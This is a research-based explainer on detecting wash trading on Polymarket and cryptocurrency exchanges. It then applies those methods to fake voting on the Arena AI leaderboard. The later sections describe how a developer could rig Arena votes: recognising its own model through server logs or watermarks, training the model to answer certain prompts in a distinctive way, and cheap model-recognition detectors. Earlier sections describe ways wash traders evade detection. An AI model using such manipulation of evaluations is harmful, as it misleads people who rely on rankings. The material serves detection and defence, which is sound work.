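These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. The difference is large because the cheapest way to produce volume is to trade shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, making it the fifth-largest market in Polymarket's history by share volume. The method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

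Dubach's 0.97% and the 24.2% are not comparable, because Dubach's figure is for the median market in early 2026 and the other is a share of all trading in earlier years. The network method found no wash trading in more than 90% of markets, so its median is zero. This is some reason to think that part of Dubach's 0.97% consists of chance meetings, though the periods and samples differ. Sirolly and colleagues also ran a pair test on their own data, which allows a closer comparison. Pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes accounted for 7.5% of all shares traded, less than a third of what the network method flagged.

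### Checking the results without known cases

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so nobody can say how often the method is right. Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figures estimates. The total also depends on the settings. If all markets share one fixed threshold, the total is 29.2% of volume at a threshold of 0.9 and 18.0% at 0.99. They chose the lowest permitted threshold and the 10% limit on spillover partly by checking that the method flagged groups that looked abnormal in diagrams of the trades, so agreement with those diagrams is not independent evidence that the method works.

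Better evidence comes from how quickly wallets close their positions and at what price, neither of which the method uses. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of those scoring 0.9 or more typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. The price typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing for 96% of the high-scoring wallets and 35% of the low-scoring ones. Traders who want to profit from a change in price would rarely behave like this, though some automated market makers might.

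With a fixed threshold of 0.8 or higher, the method also finds almost no wash trading before June 2024. If it were wrongly flagging large amounts of honest trading, it should have done so in earlier months too.

Money transfers are the most persuasive evidence because they can show that wallets share a controller without relying on their trades. In October 2024, a wallet named fengchu sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. Sirolly and colleagues traced these and further transfers to a network of 1,028 wallets, including the MAY group. The network traded 792 million shares, almost all in sports markets, and lost only $511 in total. In one week it produced 70% of the dollar volume across Polymarket's sports markets. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network.

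The wallets in other groups have names that look machine-made. More than 43,000 wallets have names of exactly ten characters, such as vOWdcRhNQl, and 93% of the volume they traded was among themselves. Sirolly and colleagues used transfers, names, trading statistics and shared partners to identify 18 clusters in all. For six of them, the table compares how much of the internal trading the network method and cycle search each flagged.

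| Cluster | Wallets | Combined profit or loss | Network method | Cycle search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | −$58 | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Fantasy | 514 | +$1,347 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| Lander | 109,142 | −$64,160 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | −$9,873 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | +$1,469 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | −$2,419 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

Cycle search found nearly all the MAY trades, which were simple exchanges between pairs, but almost none of the trades in the two largest clusters. Across the whole exchange, it flagged 26.5% of the volume that the network method flagged, while the network method flagged 80.5% of the volume that cycle search flagged. Sirolly and colleagues had altered Victor and Weintraud's procedure for this test. They dropped the requirement that a group recur, which should help it find more trades, but they also searched only within single hours,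 which should make it miss some.

The clusters are a somewhat easy test for the network method, because Sirolly and colleagues found many of the members by starting from a few suspicious wallets and adding others that often traded with them, and the method looks for the same closed trading. The test also measures only how much suspicious trading the method catches, not how many honest traders it flags. The 18 clusters account for at most about a third of the flagged volume, so most of it has no supporting evidence from transfers or names.

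### Other estimates and criticism

Estimates of wash trading differ most for Polymarket's largest market, the American presidential election. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a blockchain firm, had judged about a third of the trading on the election to be wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues flagged no trades in the markets on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win. They note the contrast but can't resolve it, because Chaos Labs did not publish its analysis.

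The finding of zero wash trading in these two markets is weaker evidence of honest trading than it looks. The method flagged nothing because the spillover was above 10% at every permitted threshold in both markets. Wash traders may have been present but too mixed in with genuine traders for any threshold to separate them. With that many genuine traders in a market, interceptions would also have been more common.

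TokenPost's *Columbia Study Reveals Widespread Wash Trading on Polymarket’s Blockchain Prediction Platform* cites critics of the broader claim, including the Rutgers statistician Harry Crane, who argues that claims of manipulation are exaggerated or politically motivated. The article gives his view in one sentence and mentions no specific fault in the method, so his view is hard to weigh against the evidence from transfers. It contrasts his view with the researchers' warning that inflated volume misleads the public about what traders believe.

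TokenPost reported that Polymarket did not comment on the findings. Yash Kanoria, one of the study's four authors, told Fortune (2025) that he hoped Polymarket would welcome the analysis because wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information to the market.

At least one other group has since used the method. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) removed likely wash trades before measuring how well Polymarket prices warn of coming events. Using the same settings on records that ran to September 2026, they flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied. They calculated scores from those markets alone, which gives honest traders less protection than a wider record would. Their study shows that other researchers find the method practical, but it doesn't test the method's accuracy.

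### Escaping the network method

The two failures in the table had different trading patterns. The TwoTrade wallets traded in triangles. Each triangle had a central wallet that took part in many triangles and two others that took part in only one. When an outsider interrupted a triangle, some wallets were left holding shares until the question was settled. Because these wallets had closed no positions, their initial score was 0, which lowered the scores of the wallets around them. Many wallets ended with scores between 0.8 and 0.9. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would have caught their trades, but the thresholds the method set for individual markets mostly did not.

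A wallet named monasa bought about 15,000 shares at a fraction of a cent each, then sold 12,000 of them to three other wallets and bought them back. It did this 280 times in a few hours, with three new wallets each time, and always kept at least 3,000 shares. The trades totaled 6.7 million shares, and the method flagged none of them.

Sirolly and colleagues cite the case as an example of avoiding detection by keeping shares in reserve. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because monasa later sold its entire holding to outsiders, and by their definition a single closure in a market is enough. But a wallet that kept its reserve until the question was settled would certainly benefit. It would start at 0 and its partners at 1, the reverse of the market maker's case. By the same equations, the wallet would end at 1/3 and its partners at 2/3, well below the lowest permitted threshold.

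Colluding wallets can also exploit the limit on spillover. Suppose 6% of each wallet's trading in a market is with outsiders. A trade between two members adds to both wallets' totals but only once to the market's volume, so trades with outsiders make up about 11% of all the volume that involves the group. The formula implies that the method then flags nothing if nobody else in the market has a high score. One real cluster is consistent with this. Its 1,823 wallets did 15% of their volume with outsiders, and the method flagged only 56% of the rest. But to trade with outsiders, a wash trader has to accept their prices and risk a loss.

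Some fake volume involves no secret partner. In a market on ice hockey's Stanley Cup, 3,866 wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5, losing a tenth of a cent per share. They traded with 12 wallets that appeared to be ordinary market makers. Sirolly and colleagues regard such trades as inauthentic, but their method generally doesn't flag them, because the two sides need not have coordinated.

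The researchers expect wash traders to adapt if an exchange starts using the method, and they can't tell whether some already have. Flagged volume fell in mid-2025, which could mean that Polymarket had cracked down, or that wash traders had stopped closing their positions or trading only with one another. An exchange could respond by changing the initial score and keeping the rest of the procedure. One score the researchers suggest would measure how little money a wallet ties up, and for how long, for each share it trades. Another would compare when a wallet and its trading partners were created, since the owners of large clusters often open thousands of wallets in quick succession.

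## How do volume, trade size and timing reveal fake trading?

Most large cryptocurrency exchanges record trades on their own computers rather than on a blockchain. They publish the price, size and time of each trade but not the accounts on either side, so outsiders can't search for accounts that trade with themselves or with each other. Outsiders can still check whether the trades as a whole look like they came from many independent people. Such checks can give good evidence that a market contains fake trades, but they measure the amount poorly and can't identify which trades are fake.

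*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies three of these checks to 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies, made on 29 exchanges from July to November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a licence from New York State's financial regulator. The paper classes the other 26 as unregulated and divides them by web traffic into 10 popular and 16 less popular exchanges.

The exchanges themselves are among the suspects. CoinMarketCap, a website that sends many traders to exchanges, ranked them almost entirely by reported volume. Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange whose volume was 70% fake ranked more than 25 places higher than it would have without the fake trades.

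### First digits

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share that begins with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow or shrink by percentages. An amount that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1 to 2 but has to grow only 11% to get from 9 to 10, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit. Trade sizes plausibly follow this pattern because they reflect the wealth of many traders, large and small.

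Trade sizes invented by a program need not follow Benford's law. If the program picks sizes evenly between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin, each digit from 1 to 9 is the first nonzero digit in 11.1% of trades, which is far fewer 1s than the law predicts and more than twice as many 9s.

All three licensed exchanges passed the test in every currency. Two of the 10 popular unregulated exchanges and half of the 16 less popular ones failed in at least one currency.

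An exchange can pass without matching the prediction very closely. On one licensed exchange, 32.75% of bitcoin trade sizes began with 1, compared with a predicted 30.1%. The usual test for such differences is chi-squared, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A score above 15.5 counts as a significant departure, and in a million trades this gap alone would produce a score of about 2,300. With that many trades, almost any real data would fail. Cong and colleagues avoided this by using the frequencies of the digits instead of the number of trades, so an exchange passes if its digits roughly match the prediction.

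A careful wash trader could also pass a Benford's law test. Numbers that follow the law still follow it when they are all multiplied by the same amount, so a program could copy genuine trade sizes from another exchange and scale them down. A market as a whole can also pass when part of it contains fake trades. *NFT Bubbles* (2023), a study of digital collectibles, found no significant departure from the law in transaction prices, but also reports estimates of wash trading in the same market, mostly outside the exchange OpenSea.

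### Round sizes

People like round numbers. Someone buying bitcoin is more likely to ask for 0.02 than for 0.0197, but a program can use either just as easily. Wash traders usually rely on programs because they need so many trades, so fake trading should flatten the peaks at round numbers in the distribution of trade sizes.

Cong and colleagues compared how often each round trade size occurred with how often the most common unrounded size nearby did. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.42% of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while no unrounded size in that range exceeded 2.54%. They repeated the comparison at multiples of 0.01 and 0.05 bitcoin, and at similar steps for the other currencies, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. All three licensed exchanges had clear peaks at round sizes, but half of the less popular unregulated exchanges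 had none in any currency.

### The largest trades

The third check concerns the largest 10% of trades on each exchange. In stock markets, very large trades become rarer according to a power law:

$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the size of a trade, and the exponent $\alpha$ usually lies between 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.5, trades above 20 bitcoin are about 35% as common as those above 10, and trades above 40 are about 35% as common as those above 20. One explanation is that investment funds vary enormously in size, and the biggest funds trade as much as they can without moving the price against themselves. Wash traders have reason to keep their orders small to avoid attention, which would leave fewer large trades than the formula predicts.

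The exponents fell within the expected range on all three licensed exchanges, half of the popular unregulated ones and three of the 16 less popular ones. Across all three checks and four currencies, the licensed exchanges failed no tests. The popular unregulated exchanges failed an average of 25.6% of their tests, and the less popular ones failed 61.8%.

### The 70% estimate

A failed test doesn't show how much of an exchange's volume is fake. To estimate that, Cong and colleagues used the licensed exchanges to work out how much unrounded volume normally accompanies a given amount of round volume. They treated any unrounded volume beyond that on the other exchanges as fake.

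Suppose round trades make up 30% of honest volume, so every $3 million of round trades comes with $7 million of unrounded ones. If an unregulated exchange reports $10 million of round trades and $90 million of unrounded ones, only about $23 million of the unrounded volume should be honest. The other $67 million, or two-thirds of its reported volume, looks fake. The share of round trades on the licensed exchanges is close to 30%, but the actual estimate came from a regression on the logarithms of weekly round and unrounded volume.

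By this method, 77.5% of the volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake. The fake share averaged about 53% on the popular exchanges and 82% on the others. Adjusting for differences in the exchanges' age, rank and web traffic lowered the overall average from over 70% to about 61%.

The estimate assumes that honest trading involves the same mix of people and programs on every exchange. If honest automated traders prefer unregulated exchanges, the method counts their trades as fake, and Cong and colleagues accept that the result would then be an upper bound. As a check, they used each pair of licensed exchanges to predict the third and found less than 5% fake volume on average. This shows that the three licensed exchanges resemble one another, but it provides little evidence about the other 26.

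Benford's law offers better support because it should hold for legitimate trading programs as well as for people. On half of the less popular exchanges, the unrounded trades deviated from it in at least one currency. On the popular exchanges they mostly followed it, so it provides less independent support for the estimates there. For example, Binance, Huobi and OKEx each failed only one or two tests and followed Benford's law in every currency, but by the round-size method, wash trading still made up more than half of their volume on average.

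Cong and colleagues also estimated fake volume from first digits. They assumed that all trades beginning with one digit were genuine, used Benford's law to calculate how much volume the other digits should account for, and repeated this for all nine digits. The median estimate was that 16.3% of volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, compared with 3.1% on licensed ones. They consider this figure too low, because the method misses fake trades that are spread across all nine digits. With estimates ranging from 16% to 78%, the evidence that many of these exchanges had fake trades is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

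### Volume that leaves the price alone

A rush of genuine buyers normally pushes a price up, and a rush of sellers pushes it down. A wash trader buys and sells equal amounts, so volume can rise sharply while the price barely moves.

Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, looked for this pattern in 707 meme coins (digital tokens inspired by internet jokes) that had more than doubled in price over three months. They flagged any day on which a token's volume rose by more than 500% from the day before while its price changed by less than 5%. This produced 3,264 flags across 377 tokens.

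These tokens traded on blockchains, so the researchers could look at the accounts involved. They found further evidence of wash trading for 1,014 of the flags, or 31%. In 958 of those cases, at least one account had bought and sold almost the same amount of the token within the day. The researchers also checked for days when nearly all the volume came from accounts that both bought and sold, and for the same accounts reappearing every time a token was flagged.

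The remaining 69% may still include wash trading, because an owner who bought through one account and sold through another could pass the main check. An honest day trader who changed his mind could fail it, so the 31% may include some innocent cases.

The 500% threshold is also easy to cross because trading in many of these tokens was thin. On the days with further evidence of wash trading, the median volume was only $830. If a token has $100 of trades on Monday, it crosses the threshold with a little over $600 on Tuesday, which a handful of people buying and selling could produce. The rule should be more reliable in a busy market, where honest volume rarely grows that much in a day without news that also moves the price.

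### Volume that outgrows open interest

Another comparison uses open interest, the total size of the positions that traders hold in a futures market at a given moment. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on futures exchanges, defines it as the sum of long positions, which gain when the price rises, and short positions, which gain when it falls. Exchanges may count it differently, so figures from two sources can differ by a factor of two.

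Volume counts every trade, while open interest changes only when traders open or close positions. If two accounts with the same owner pass 100 contracts back and forth 50 times, they add 10,000 contracts to the volume and leave open interest unchanged. A sharp rise in volume with no lasting change in open interest is therefore a reason to investigate.

Nobody appears to have tested this comparison against known wash trades, but the way volume and open interest work suggests that it would flag some honest traders and miss some wash traders. Honest day traders and market makers also generate heavy volume and finish the day with no position, so an investigator would need to know what is normal for similar contracts. A wash trader can also raise open interest by taking a long position in one account and the matching short position in another. These positions count toward open interest even though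 his gains and losses cancel out. He can leave them open for as long as he likes, but he has to put up collateral for both accounts.

### Gaps that are too regular

A wash trader can make one large trade or many small ones. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) points out that a series of small trades of different sizes is harder to spot but also changes the rate at which trades arrive. The timing may therefore be suspicious even if the trade sizes look normal.

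When many people trade independently at a steady average rate, the gaps between their trades follow an exponential distribution. If the average gap is $\mu$, the chance that a gap lasts longer than $t$ is

$$P(\text{gap} > t) = e^{-t/\mu}$$

The coefficient of variation of the time gaps between trades is their standard deviation, which measures their spread, divided by their mean. It is 1 for independent trades and close to 0 for a program that trades on a timer.

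*From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) applied this ratio to Second Uncle Coin, a meme coin whose creators stole investors' money in July 2022. During the fake trading before the theft, the gaps between trades averaged 2.8 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.4 minutes, a ratio of 0.14. The table compares gaps like these with those of independent traders whose gaps have the same average. The percentages are calculated from the two distributions, assuming that the program's gaps follow a bell curve.

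| Length of gap | Independent traders | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 30% | Almost none |
| 2 to 3.6 minutes | 21% | 95% |
| Over 5.6 minutes | 14% | Almost none |

These two patterns are easy to tell apart with a few dozen gaps, but the choice of threshold matters in less extreme cases. Song and colleagues treat a ratio below 0.8 as abnormal in this example, but elsewhere they suggest flagging only trades whose average gap is more than 10 times the standard deviation. Second Uncle Coin's average gap was 7 times the standard deviation, so the stricter rule would have missed it.

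The test also works much better when investigators can see which account made each trade. At least 10 accounts together made more than 5,000 trades in Second Uncle Coin within 24 hours, or about one every 17 seconds. An average gap of 2.8 minutes fits that total only if the gaps are measured separately for each account. If 10 programs each traded exactly every 2.8 minutes, starting at random times, and the exchange published their trades as a single list, the ratio for that list would typically be about 0.9, which Song and colleagues would consider normal.

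Regular timing isn't proof of fraud, since honest people also use programs to buy on a schedule. And a wash trader can defeat a test for regular timing by adding random delays.

### Known wash trades at Mt. Gox

In 2014 hackers leaked the internal records of Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange. The records identify the account on each side of every trade. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li (2023) used these records to find 115,275 trades between June 2011 and May 2013 in which the same account was both buyer and seller. These made up 2.1% of all trades in the period and 1.4% of the bitcoin traded.

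The researchers could then run the indirect tests separately on the known wash trades and on all other trades. They also tried two tests that the economists Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti had used. One checks whether activity in ten-minute periods is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The other counts structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting shifts in the level of trading.

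| Test | Known wash trades | Other trades | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits: chi-squared score | 69.7 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Peaks at round sizes | Missing in 11 of 12 comparisons | Present in all 12 | Yes, after adjustment |
| Largest trades: two estimates of the exponent | 1.88 and 1.58 | 2.67 and 2.05 | No, reversed |
| Number of trades: distance from log-normal | 0.22 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Structural breaks per month in the logarithm of volume | 7.32 | 0 | Yes |

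The Benford's law test did well and needed no settings. The test of the largest trades gave the wrong answer, because the wash trades had exponents between 1 and 2, the range that is supposed to indicate honest trading, and the other trades did not. This weakens one of the three tests that Cong and colleagues used, though their 77.5% estimate relies on round trade sizes instead.

The test for round sizes also failed at first, because neither group had peaks under Cong and colleagues' definition of a round size. That definition suited a few months in 2019 when bitcoin's price was fairly stable. At Mt. Gox the price ranged from about $1 to $400, and some trades exceeded 34,000 bitcoin. A multiple of 0.1 is a round size for someone buying about 1 bitcoin, but someone buying about 300 is more likely to round to a multiple of 10. The test worked once Aloosh and Li sorted trades by size and used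 a suitable definition for each size range. They could tell which definitions worked because they already knew which trades were fake, but an investigator at another exchange would have to choose definitions without knowing that.

The test for structural breaks was similarly sensitive. It separated the two groups using the logarithm of volume or of the number of trades, but not using the original figures.

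These successes come from comparing a group of only wash trades with a group that supposedly had none, but in a real market the two are mixed. At Mt. Gox, where 2.1% of trades were known to be fake, adding them to the rest would shift the share of each first digit by only about 2% of the difference between the two groups. A Benford test on the whole exchange would probably have found nothing. The tests should work better on exchanges where most of the volume is fake, as Cong and colleagues believe it was on many of the exchanges they studied.

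The supposedly honest group may also contain wash trades between accounts with the same owner, since Mt. Gox let people open as many accounts as they liked. The known cases are the crudest kind of wash trade, which many exchanges now block.

Aloosh and Li stress that all these tests apply to groups of trades and can't show whether a single trade is fake. But they were able to narrow the search to ten-minute periods. Wash trades at Mt. Gox were numerous and small, with a median size of 0.01 bitcoin, compared with 0.62 for other trades. So the researchers scored each period by counting the periods in roughly the previous day that had both fewer trades and a larger median size. This score identified periods with wash trading about as well as scores based on first digits, round sizes or the log-normal distribution, and combining all four added almost nothing. Aloosh and Li recommend that investigators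 use the score to decide where to look first.

### A sudden change on Bitget

In *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (July 2026), Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues examined how prices, volume and the number of trades normally vary together, and looked for an exchange where this relationship no longer held. Their data covered bitcoin, ether and XRP on Binance, Bitget, Kraken and KuCoin from April to June 2025.

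On 21 May, the number of bitcoin and ether trades on Bitget jumped and stayed high, without a matching rise in volume or price movements. The average bitcoin trade shrank from 0.0078 to 0.0024 bitcoin, and the average ether trade from 0.66 to 0.027 ether. The average number of seconds per minute with a bitcoin trade rose from 12 to 55.5. When the researchers removed the smallest trades, minutes with no trading reappeared.

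Several measures changed at the same time. On the other exchanges, minutes with more trades also had more volume, but on Bitget the correlation between the two fell almost to zero for long stretches. The number of trades in one minute also predicted the number in later minutes less well. The approximate entropy of the trade counts, which measures how rarely short patterns repeat, rose sharply.

These trades were suspicious because their timing was too random, whereas the timing in Second Uncle Coin was too regular. Genuine trades come in bursts because people react to the same news and to one another. After 21 May, Bitget had roughly 180 bitcoin trades a minute. If that many trades arrived independently at a steady average rate, about 57 seconds of each minute would contain at least one, which is close to the 55.5 that the researchers measured. This rough calculation suggests that the new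 trades arrived much as they would by chance, without the bursts of a real market. A wash trader could produce this pattern by adding random delays to pass the test for regular gaps.

However, Zwydak and colleagues mention innocent explanations, such as changes in trading programs, in how orders are split up, and in how market makers operate. XRP trading on Bitget didn't change in the same way, which makes a new exchange-wide method of reporting trades unlikely but leaves the other explanations open. The extra trades also added oddly little volume if their purpose was to make the exchange look busy on websites that rank by volume.

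The researchers say that their results don't prove wash trading and that the method can't identify individual wash trades, because that would require data on accounts or orders. The method can show that an exchange began to behave differently on a particular date. But if an exchange's level of fake trading were constant, there would be no such date, and investigators would have to compare the exchange with others.

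## What takes the place of the counterparty when the transaction is a vote?

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and the methods that identify individual wash traders start from that pair of accounts. A vote on Arena involves only the voter's account, because the two models whose answers the voter chooses between don't have accounts. A developer can still be on both sides of a vote if it controls both the voter and one of the models. But Arena's voting records identify only the models, so investigators need other evidence to work out who controls the voter.

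### A trade and a vote compared

| Element | Trade on an exchange | Vote on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Two, a buyer and a seller | One, the voter |
| Terms | A price and a quantity | A winner or a tie |
| Position | Each side holds more or less than before | Nobody holds anything |
| Reversal | An opposite trade closes the position | An opposite vote undoes the attacker's work |
| Cost | Fees, capital and the risk of a loss | Time and accounts |
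| Choice of partner | Normally none, but two traders can arrange to meet | None, because Arena draws both models |

A wash trader wants to end with the position he started with. Investigators look for trades that return to the starting position because few honest traders would bother to make them. A self-dealing voter, however, wants a lasting change in the ranking. His votes never balance out because a vote against the target model would cancel an earlier vote for it.

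Votes also have no price, so investigators can't check whether it barely moved between two transactions, as they could on Polymarket.

Wash traders usually pay something for their volume. Victor and Weintraud put the fees on the $159 million of wash trading they found at about $478,000, since both exchanges charged 0.3%. Voting on Arena is free. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

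$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, including abandoned battles as well as votes, and $m$ is the most actions the leaderboard allows per account. The brackets mean rounding up. The three costs are for opening an account, taking an action and learning to recognise the target model. Without limits on accounts, the last term, at most $440, is almost the whole cost. If each account could start only 100 battles, the simulated attack that took 206,000 battles to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place would need 2,060 accounts. Such a limit makes the attack more expensive and gives investigators more accounts to connect with one another.

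Traders normally can't choose whom they trade with either, but Sirolly and colleagues explain that someone with two wallets can usually trade with themselves by placing matching orders in quick succession, at a price between the best existing offers to buy and to sell. A voter can only keep abandoning battles until the target model appears.

### Why cycle search and the closing score don't work

Closed-cycle search needs arrows that lead from account to account and back to the start. If we draw an arrow from each voter to the model they voted for, no arrow leaves a model, so no path can return to its start. The search would therefore find nothing on any leaderboard, however many of its votes were self-dealt.

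We could instead leave out the voters and draw an arrow from the losing model to the winner. Cycles are then common. If model A beats B in 54 of 100 battles and B beats A in the other 46, the arrows between them form a cycle. The rating formula depends on such cycles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model has a unique, finite set of ratings only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. That condition makes the whole leaderboard a single strongly connected component, the structure that Victor and Weintraud search for as a first sign of wash trading.

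The second step would do no better. It looks for sets of trades in which every account buys as much as it sells. Applied to models, it would pick out sets of votes in which each model won as often as it lost. Among evenly matched models, those votes barely change the ratings, so an attacker would have little reason to cast them.

The network method fails on votes because its initial score depends on whether a wallet has built up a position and then sold nearly all of it. The number of votes a voter has cast for a model can only rise, so every voter's initial score is zero. The later rounds only redistribute these scores, so every final score is also zero.

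An investigator could start with a different score, such as one based on when people opened their accounts, but replacing the trading partners is harder. Dishonest voters have no recorded dealings with one another, and the models they vote for also receive votes from thousands of honest people.

The spillover formula gives an idea of the difficulty if the suspected group is the target model and the dishonest voters. In the simulated attack on first place, the attacker cast 3,127 votes in battles with the target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already been in 47,703 other battles. Votes within the group make up 3,127 of 50,830, so the spillover is about 94%, far above the method's limit of 10%.

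Some financial transactions also involve only one trader. On exchanges such as Uniswap, people trade against a shared pool of funds that a program manages. Victor and Weintraud left these exchanges out of their study and considered it an open question how anyone would wash trade on them. But a person who buys from a pool still holds what they bought, so an investigator can at least check whether they soon sold it back.

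### When a developer controls both the voter and the model

If a developer hosts its own model, Arena forwards the voter's prompt to the developer's server and returns the answer to the voter. If the voter is working for the developer, the developer both sends and receives the prompt, with Arena in between.

This loop lets the developer recognise its own model almost perfectly. Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that a developer could log every answer its server produces and check the answers on Arena against the log. It could also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text that only the developer knows how to detect, or train the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain prompts.

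Developers receive this traffic. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, analysed 197,217 conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. They used the data to study how often people repeat prompts, and developers have other innocent reasons to keep such logs. A developer that serves its own model can collect every prompt that Arena sends to it. Under Arena's policy at the time, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving its models.

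A log would also leave an investigator with less evidence to find. The simulated attacker would be expected to cast about 10,000 mistaken votes, while a developer that looked up each answer in the log would cast almost none.

But the log covers only the developer's own models and doesn't show which model wrote the other answer, so a developer that wants to vote against a particular rival still has to recognise that rival by its style. A developer sees more of the prompts if it enters more models. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one model variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

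### Matching the two sides

An exchange that knows its customers can compare the owners of two accounts. Arena knows which company made each model but may know little about the person voting. To link voters to developers, it would need voters to identify themselves, and it would need a list of each developer's employees and contractors. Another possibility is to examine the developer's server logs and a record of who searched them and when. Only the search record could show that somebody had used the logs to recognise answers on Arena.

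When Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena was already adding a login. They suggest tying accounts to an email address, phone number or social media profile, which would make each new account more expensive. They also warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

Exchanges provide some evidence that identity checks reduce wash trading. IDEX introduced them in July 2019, and Victor and Weintraud found less wash trading there afterwards. But wash trading on IDEX had been falling since the start of that year, and traders were moving to exchanges like Uniswap, so the checks may not have been the cause.

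Even a confirmed match between voter and developer would prove less than a match between buyer and seller does on an exchange. Victor and Weintraud see no innocent explanation when the same account bought and sold, but an employee who votes for her employer's model may simply have preferred its answer. A leaderboard could refuse to count employees' votes as a precaution, but it would have to examine how the employees voted to show that the votes were self-dealt.

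Real people paid by a developer would be the hardest to match to that developer. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, distinguish forged votes, which would not exist without the attacker, from altered votes, which would otherwise have had a different result. A fake account forges votes, while a regular visitor paid to favour a model alters them. Turning a loss into a win does about twice as much damage as adding a win, because it also takes a win from the rival. The regular visitor's account has a genuine history and probably no technical connection to the developer, so the more damaging votes may also be harder to trace.

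Khosravi and Huo's own method calculates how many corrupted votes a claim about two models can withstand, without identifying who cast any vote. If one model wins 54% of its battles with another, every 100 further battles allow the claim to withstand close to 8 more forged votes, or 4 more altered ones. On 1.8 million Arena votes, clear leads could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When the researchers tested all pairs of models together, they could not certify GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all. The method can therefore alert readers to close rankings, but it can't identify the votes that Arena should remove.

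### Evidence that links voters

Investigators who can't see the developer's side may still be able to show that one party controls many of the voting accounts. They might find accounts that share an internet address or a device, were created within minutes of one another, or send the same unusual prompts. An email address at the developer's domain would link an account directly to the developer.

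Wallet creation times were informative on Polymarket. The wallet monasa traded back and forth with 1,811 others, all opened within 18 minutes one morning in December 2024. A similar burst of new accounts on Arena would be suspicious, but a mention on a popular website could also bring many new voters at once. Shared IP addresses can be innocent too, since students at one university may use the same network.

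A repeated prompt is useful evidence only if it is rare, because many people try the same puzzles on a chatbot, such as asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates from Cohere's conversations, they lost about 20% of the conversations on average and 26.5% in March 2025. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A long, oddly worded question that appears in a handful of accounts and nowhere else is more useful evidence.

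Outside attackers have a reason to reuse prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained a separate detector for each prompt, at a cost of about $2.20. A developer that can look up its answers in a log doesn't need a detector, so it can use a new prompt every time.

Any single link can also arise by chance, because a leaderboard has so many pairs of accounts. The 477,322 users in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' data form about 114 billion pairs. If one pair in a million shared some feature by coincidence, about 114,000 pairs would share it. A pair that shared two unrelated features of this kind would be far more convincing, because we would expect only about 0.1 such pairs by coincidence.

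### A graph of six voters and four models

Once investigators have linked some accounts, they can look at which models those accounts support. One way is to draw a graph with voters on one side and models on the other. A line joins each voter to each model they voted for, and a thicker line means more votes.

In an invented example, models A, B, C and D are almost equally good, and B ranks just above A. Six accounts each judge every pair of models twice, which makes 12 battles per account. A appears in six of these, B meets C or D in four, and C meets D in two. Somebody opened accounts 1, 2 and 3 on the same device within ten minutes. Nothing connects the other three accounts.

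| Account | Votes for A, out of 6 | Votes against B when A was absent, out of 4 | Votes that helped A against B, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

On the graph, accounts 1, 2, 3 and 6 all have thick lines to A. The three linked accounts voted for A in 17 of their 18 chances to do so. If honest voters pick each model half the time, three honest accounts would vote for A at least this often about once in 13,800 tries.

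A graph of winning votes misses some of the evidence, because a vote for C or D over B also helps A. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always improve one model's ranking, since honest votes should sometimes hurt it. The last column of the table counts the votes that helped A, excluding battles between C and D. The linked accounts helped A in 27 of 30 votes, which would happen about once in 237,000 tries with honest voters.

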